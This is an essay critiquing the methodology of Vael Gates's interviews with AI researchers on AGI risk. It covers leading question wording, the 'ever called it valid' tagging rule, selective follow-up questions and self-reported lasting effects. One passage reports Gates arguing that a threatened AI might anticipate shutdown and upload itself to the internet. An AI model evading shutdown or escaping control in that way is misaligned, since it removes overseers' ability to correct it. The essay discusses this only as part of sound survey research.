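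Four minutes into the interview, Gates gave the speech about AI progress and asked whether AGI would ever exist. The neuroscientist thought it very unlikely with current methods. Over the next 15 minutes, Gates raised the idea that making current systems larger might be enough, and said that DeepMind and OpenAI had gotten surprising results. The neuroscientist granted that they might keep advancing, but stayed skeptical.

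After about 22 minutes Gates introduced the CEO AI and spent over a minute explaining why its owner might fail to give it the right goals. Gates said that people are bad at turning human values into mathematics, and that this might become even harder in the future, though that was an open question. Gates asked for an opinion of the alignment argument only after this explanation. The neuroscientist replied, "Oh, I completely agree." An answer like this would be tagged "valid" and counted among the 55 out of 95 that produced the 58% figure.

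So the 58% measures how researchers responded to an argument that Gates had just explained to them, not what they believed beforehand. Explaining it first was reasonable because, as Gates said in the Stanford talk, very few interviewees knew the details of either argument, so most probably had no settled opinion to report. But Gates presented each argument without the usual replies to it, which often makes an argument sound more convincing.

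Both questions also combined the claim that a system would behave in a certain way with the claim that this would be dangerous. When Gates put the instrumental incentives argument to the audience at the talk, one person typed, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." Interviewees could have had the same doubt, and the tags "valid" and "invalid" do not separate the two claims.

Gates's wording also varied. In the team's published example of the alignment question, Gates says only that the difficulty of specifying human values "might continue", whereas the neuroscientist heard that it might get worse. On the first day of interviews, Gates asked David Duvenaud for his AGI timelines without giving the speech about AI progress. It's hard to know how much these differences affected the answers, but in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the predicted date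 by about a century.

### The same complaint about AI Impacts

Some researchers have objected to the way AI Impacts asks its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the 2023 survey and declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He argued that almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen.

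Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about how the survey did so. Other critics suspected that AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organizations had influenced the questions. Grace replied that she had written what she considered one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assume.

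Dietterich's and van Erven's objections were not about Gates's interviews and only partly apply to them. Before discussing AGI's dangers, Gates asked whether it would ever exist, so doubters could say no, but then asked them to imagine a CEO AI anyway. Gates also described how things might go wrong, which van Erven found missing from the survey. The description made the question clearer but also more leading, since a vivid example makes a danger easier to believe in.

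### What a conversation adds

Dietterich also pointed out that the survey did not ask people to justify their predictions. An interviewer can ask for reasons and notice when someone has misunderstood. The neuroscientist forgot the second half of the AGI question and guessed that it was about what AGI would look like, so Gates repeated it. Some interviewees said they already worked on alignment when they meant the safety of current systems, and the team gave them a separate tag. On a questionnaire, they would have looked the same as people who did work on alignment. McLean later took an even more qualitative approach with AI safety experts, partly to capture ideas that are too vague or intuitive to quantify.

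The same flexibility gave Gates more influence over the answers. In the talk, Gates described the interviews as dialogues and recalled often pushing back on objections. When people said they could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that it might foresee this and upload itself to the internet. When they suggested not telling the AI it could be shut down, Gates argued that it would work this out. To people who thought human creativity was special, Gates pointed out that evolution had produced humans, so engineers might manage something similar. Gates also steered people away from discussing consciousness. The order of the questions was part of the debate too, because Gates used the instrumental incentives question to respond to people who said developers would test their systems first.

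Gates was not neutral about AI risk and told the audience at the end of the talk that there was "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI". Interviewees may not have known how strongly Gates felt, but they could probably tell which side Gates was arguing.

In the notes published with *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates listed several things that had probably helped, including the interviewer's friendly manner, decent knowledge of AI and the safety arguments, and status markers such as a Stanford fellowship. Gates also suspected that interviewers need to belong, at least loosely, to the researcher's group.

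If that's right, a colder or less knowledgeable interviewer could have used the same script and got different percentages. Gates conducted all 97 interviews, so there is no way to tell how different. Friendliness might make people either reluctant to disagree or more comfortable doing so, but it didn't stop 58 people from calling the alignment argument invalid at some point.

### Questions that Gates did not ask everyone

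Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen whether they would work on alignment, because the question might frustrate them. This is sensible in a conversation, but it makes the answers hard to count. An answer about working on alignment is recorded for 37 of the 55 people who called the alignment argument valid, but for only 13 of the 40 who responded to the argument and never called it valid.

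The result therefore depends on the denominator. Among people who answered both questions, 12 of the 37 who called the argument valid (32%) were interested in alignment research or already doing it, almost the same share as the four of 13 (31%) who never called it valid. When people who did not answer both questions are included, the figures are 12 of 55 (22%) and four of 40 (10%), which makes accepting the argument appear to double a person's interest.

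The second comparison is not very reliable either. Gates may have put the question to the skeptics who seemed most open to it, which would make skeptics as a group look more interested than they were. There were also only 13 people, so the 95% confidence interval for their 31% runs from about 13% to 58%, and a large difference in either direction is still possible.

The question about changing one's mind has the same problem, since Gates tended to skip people who seemed unlikely to say yes, especially if they were frustrated with the interview. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. Gates called the 41% inflated. Dividing by all 97 interviewees gives 25%, but this assumes that none of the other 39 changed their minds. Some might have said yes if asked, since Gates only began asking the question explicitly partway through the study. The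 true figure is probably between the two.

Neither percentage measures how many people Gates won over to the arguments. The question was whether they had changed their mind on *anything*, so someone could have said yes after revising a timeline or learning what "alignment" means. The answers had almost no correlation with accepting the alignment argument (0.01) and a weak one with accepting the instrumental incentives argument (0.10).

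### What counted as "valid"

Many interviewees said different things at different points in the interview. The team classified anyone who ever called an argument valid as "valid", whatever else they said. It classified answers about AGI the same way, so the 73 people who said it would happen include nine who also said it wouldn't.

The published totals show how much this rule matters. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 58 called it invalid at some point. The other 37 never did, but some of them may have given only an uncertain answer, so at most 39% accepted the argument without ever rejecting it. At least 18 people accepted and rejected it at different points.

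| Claim | People counted | Ever accepted it | Ever rejected it | Accepted it and never rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will happen | 97 | 73 (75%) | 30 (31%) | 64 (66%) |
| Alignment argument | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) | At most 37 (39%) |
| Instrumental incentives argument | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) | At most 40 (44%) |

If anyone who ever called an argument invalid were instead counted as rejecting it, most interviewees would count as rejecting both arguments. That rule would be no fairer, because people think aloud in conversation, and someone who raises an objection may still find the argument convincing overall. The majority for AGI holds under both rules, but the majorities for the two arguments do not.

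The rule is especially likely to count people as agreeing when the interviewer argues back. Someone might reject the alignment argument, then concede that it has a point after hearing Gates's reply. If the tagger marks the concession as "valid", that person counts the same as the neuroscientist who agreed completely. In the talk, Gates also grouped hesitant answers, such as "Yes, that seems like it might happen", with those of people who found the instrumental incentives argument valid. Using each person's final position would resolve mixed answers, but Gates had the most time to influence that position.

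Gates preferred to count only people who had accepted both arguments, considering this stricter measure more robust than either answer alone. Of the 68 academics who responded to both, 44% met this standard. The measure still relies on the "ever said valid" rule, so it doesn't measure how many people accepted both arguments consistently.

The tags may also contain errors. The team called the tagging, most of it by Huang, "somewhat haphazard". It was not blinded, for example by hiding information about the interviewee that might influence a judgment, and Gates did not check all of it. The team also did not publish any measure of how often two people tagging the same transcript separately would agree, which is the usual way to check whether tags are reliable.

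A few tagging errors could change the result. If a second tagger decided that eight of the 55 people had not actually called the alignment argument valid, the share who accepted it would fall below half. Errors in the other direction could just as easily raise the share, and there is no evidence that Huang's mistakes favored one side.

The team invited other researchers to tag the data more systematically, and *Interviews* links to the public transcripts and a sample of tagged quotes. Nobody seems to have published such a retagging. Field used Claude to extract objections but did not check the original tags. Anyone who retags the data will have to leave out 14 of the 97 interviewees because their transcripts are not public.

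### Whether the effects lasted

The claim that the interviews changed researchers' beliefs rests mostly on an email Gates sent almost five months after the last of the academic interviews. About half of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. They answered yes or no, so a small shift counted the same as a complete change of view. The question also did not specify a direction, so someone who became more confident that the arguments were wrong could truthfully have said yes.

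About 45% of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. The team took this as a sign that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting. People who already agreed may also have had less to learn. Reporting a lasting effect does not necessarily mean becoming more concerned about AI risk.

The replies also went to the person who had conducted the interview, so participants may have shifted their answers toward what they thought the researcher hoped to hear, which is called a demand effect. The same email asked for permission to publish the transcript, so participants were also deciding whether to do Gates a favor. But a demand effect can't have been overwhelming, because 40 of the 82 reported no lasting effect and 70 said they had taken no new action.

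The interviews had no comparison group. PaLM, Gato and other new systems came out between the interviews and the follow-up email, and some researchers may have credited the interview with a change that would have happened anyway. A better test would have been to ask researchers for their views in advance, interview a randomly chosen half, and later ask both halves again.

Non-response hardly affects this result, because 82 of the 86 people replied. Whatever the other four would have said, the share reporting a lasting effect would be between 49% and 53%. Gates also found that some people's comments suggested the effect on their beliefs had meant something to them. But a high response rate doesn't make the answers accurate, and it may partly reflect goodwill toward Gates, which might also lead people to give pleasing answers.

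Reports of a lasting effect had a correlation of 0.49 with reports of mind-changing during the interview, which is better evidence that the answers were not random. However, both are self-reports to the same interviewer, and someone eager to please could have said yes twice. Gates called the relationship "a bit circular". It is also imperfect, since seven of the 19 people who had said they had not changed their mind about anything and later answered the email still reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

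New actions at work are closer to what field-builders want. Of the 13 people who had voiced interest in alignment research, 11 answered the question about such actions, and none reported one. Strangely, of the 28 people who had turned down alignment research and answered the question, seven (25%) said they had done something new. At that rate, about three of the 11 would have said yes, and there was only about a 4% chance that none would. With so many comparisons in the data, this could still be a fluke.

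Gates did not ask what the new actions were, so they may not have involved alignment research. Gates suggested that one might have been getting a colleague involved. Nearly all of the 12 people who reported new actions had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, which makes it more believable that the interview taught them something. But the people who sounded most likely to take up alignment research had apparently not started by the end of July.
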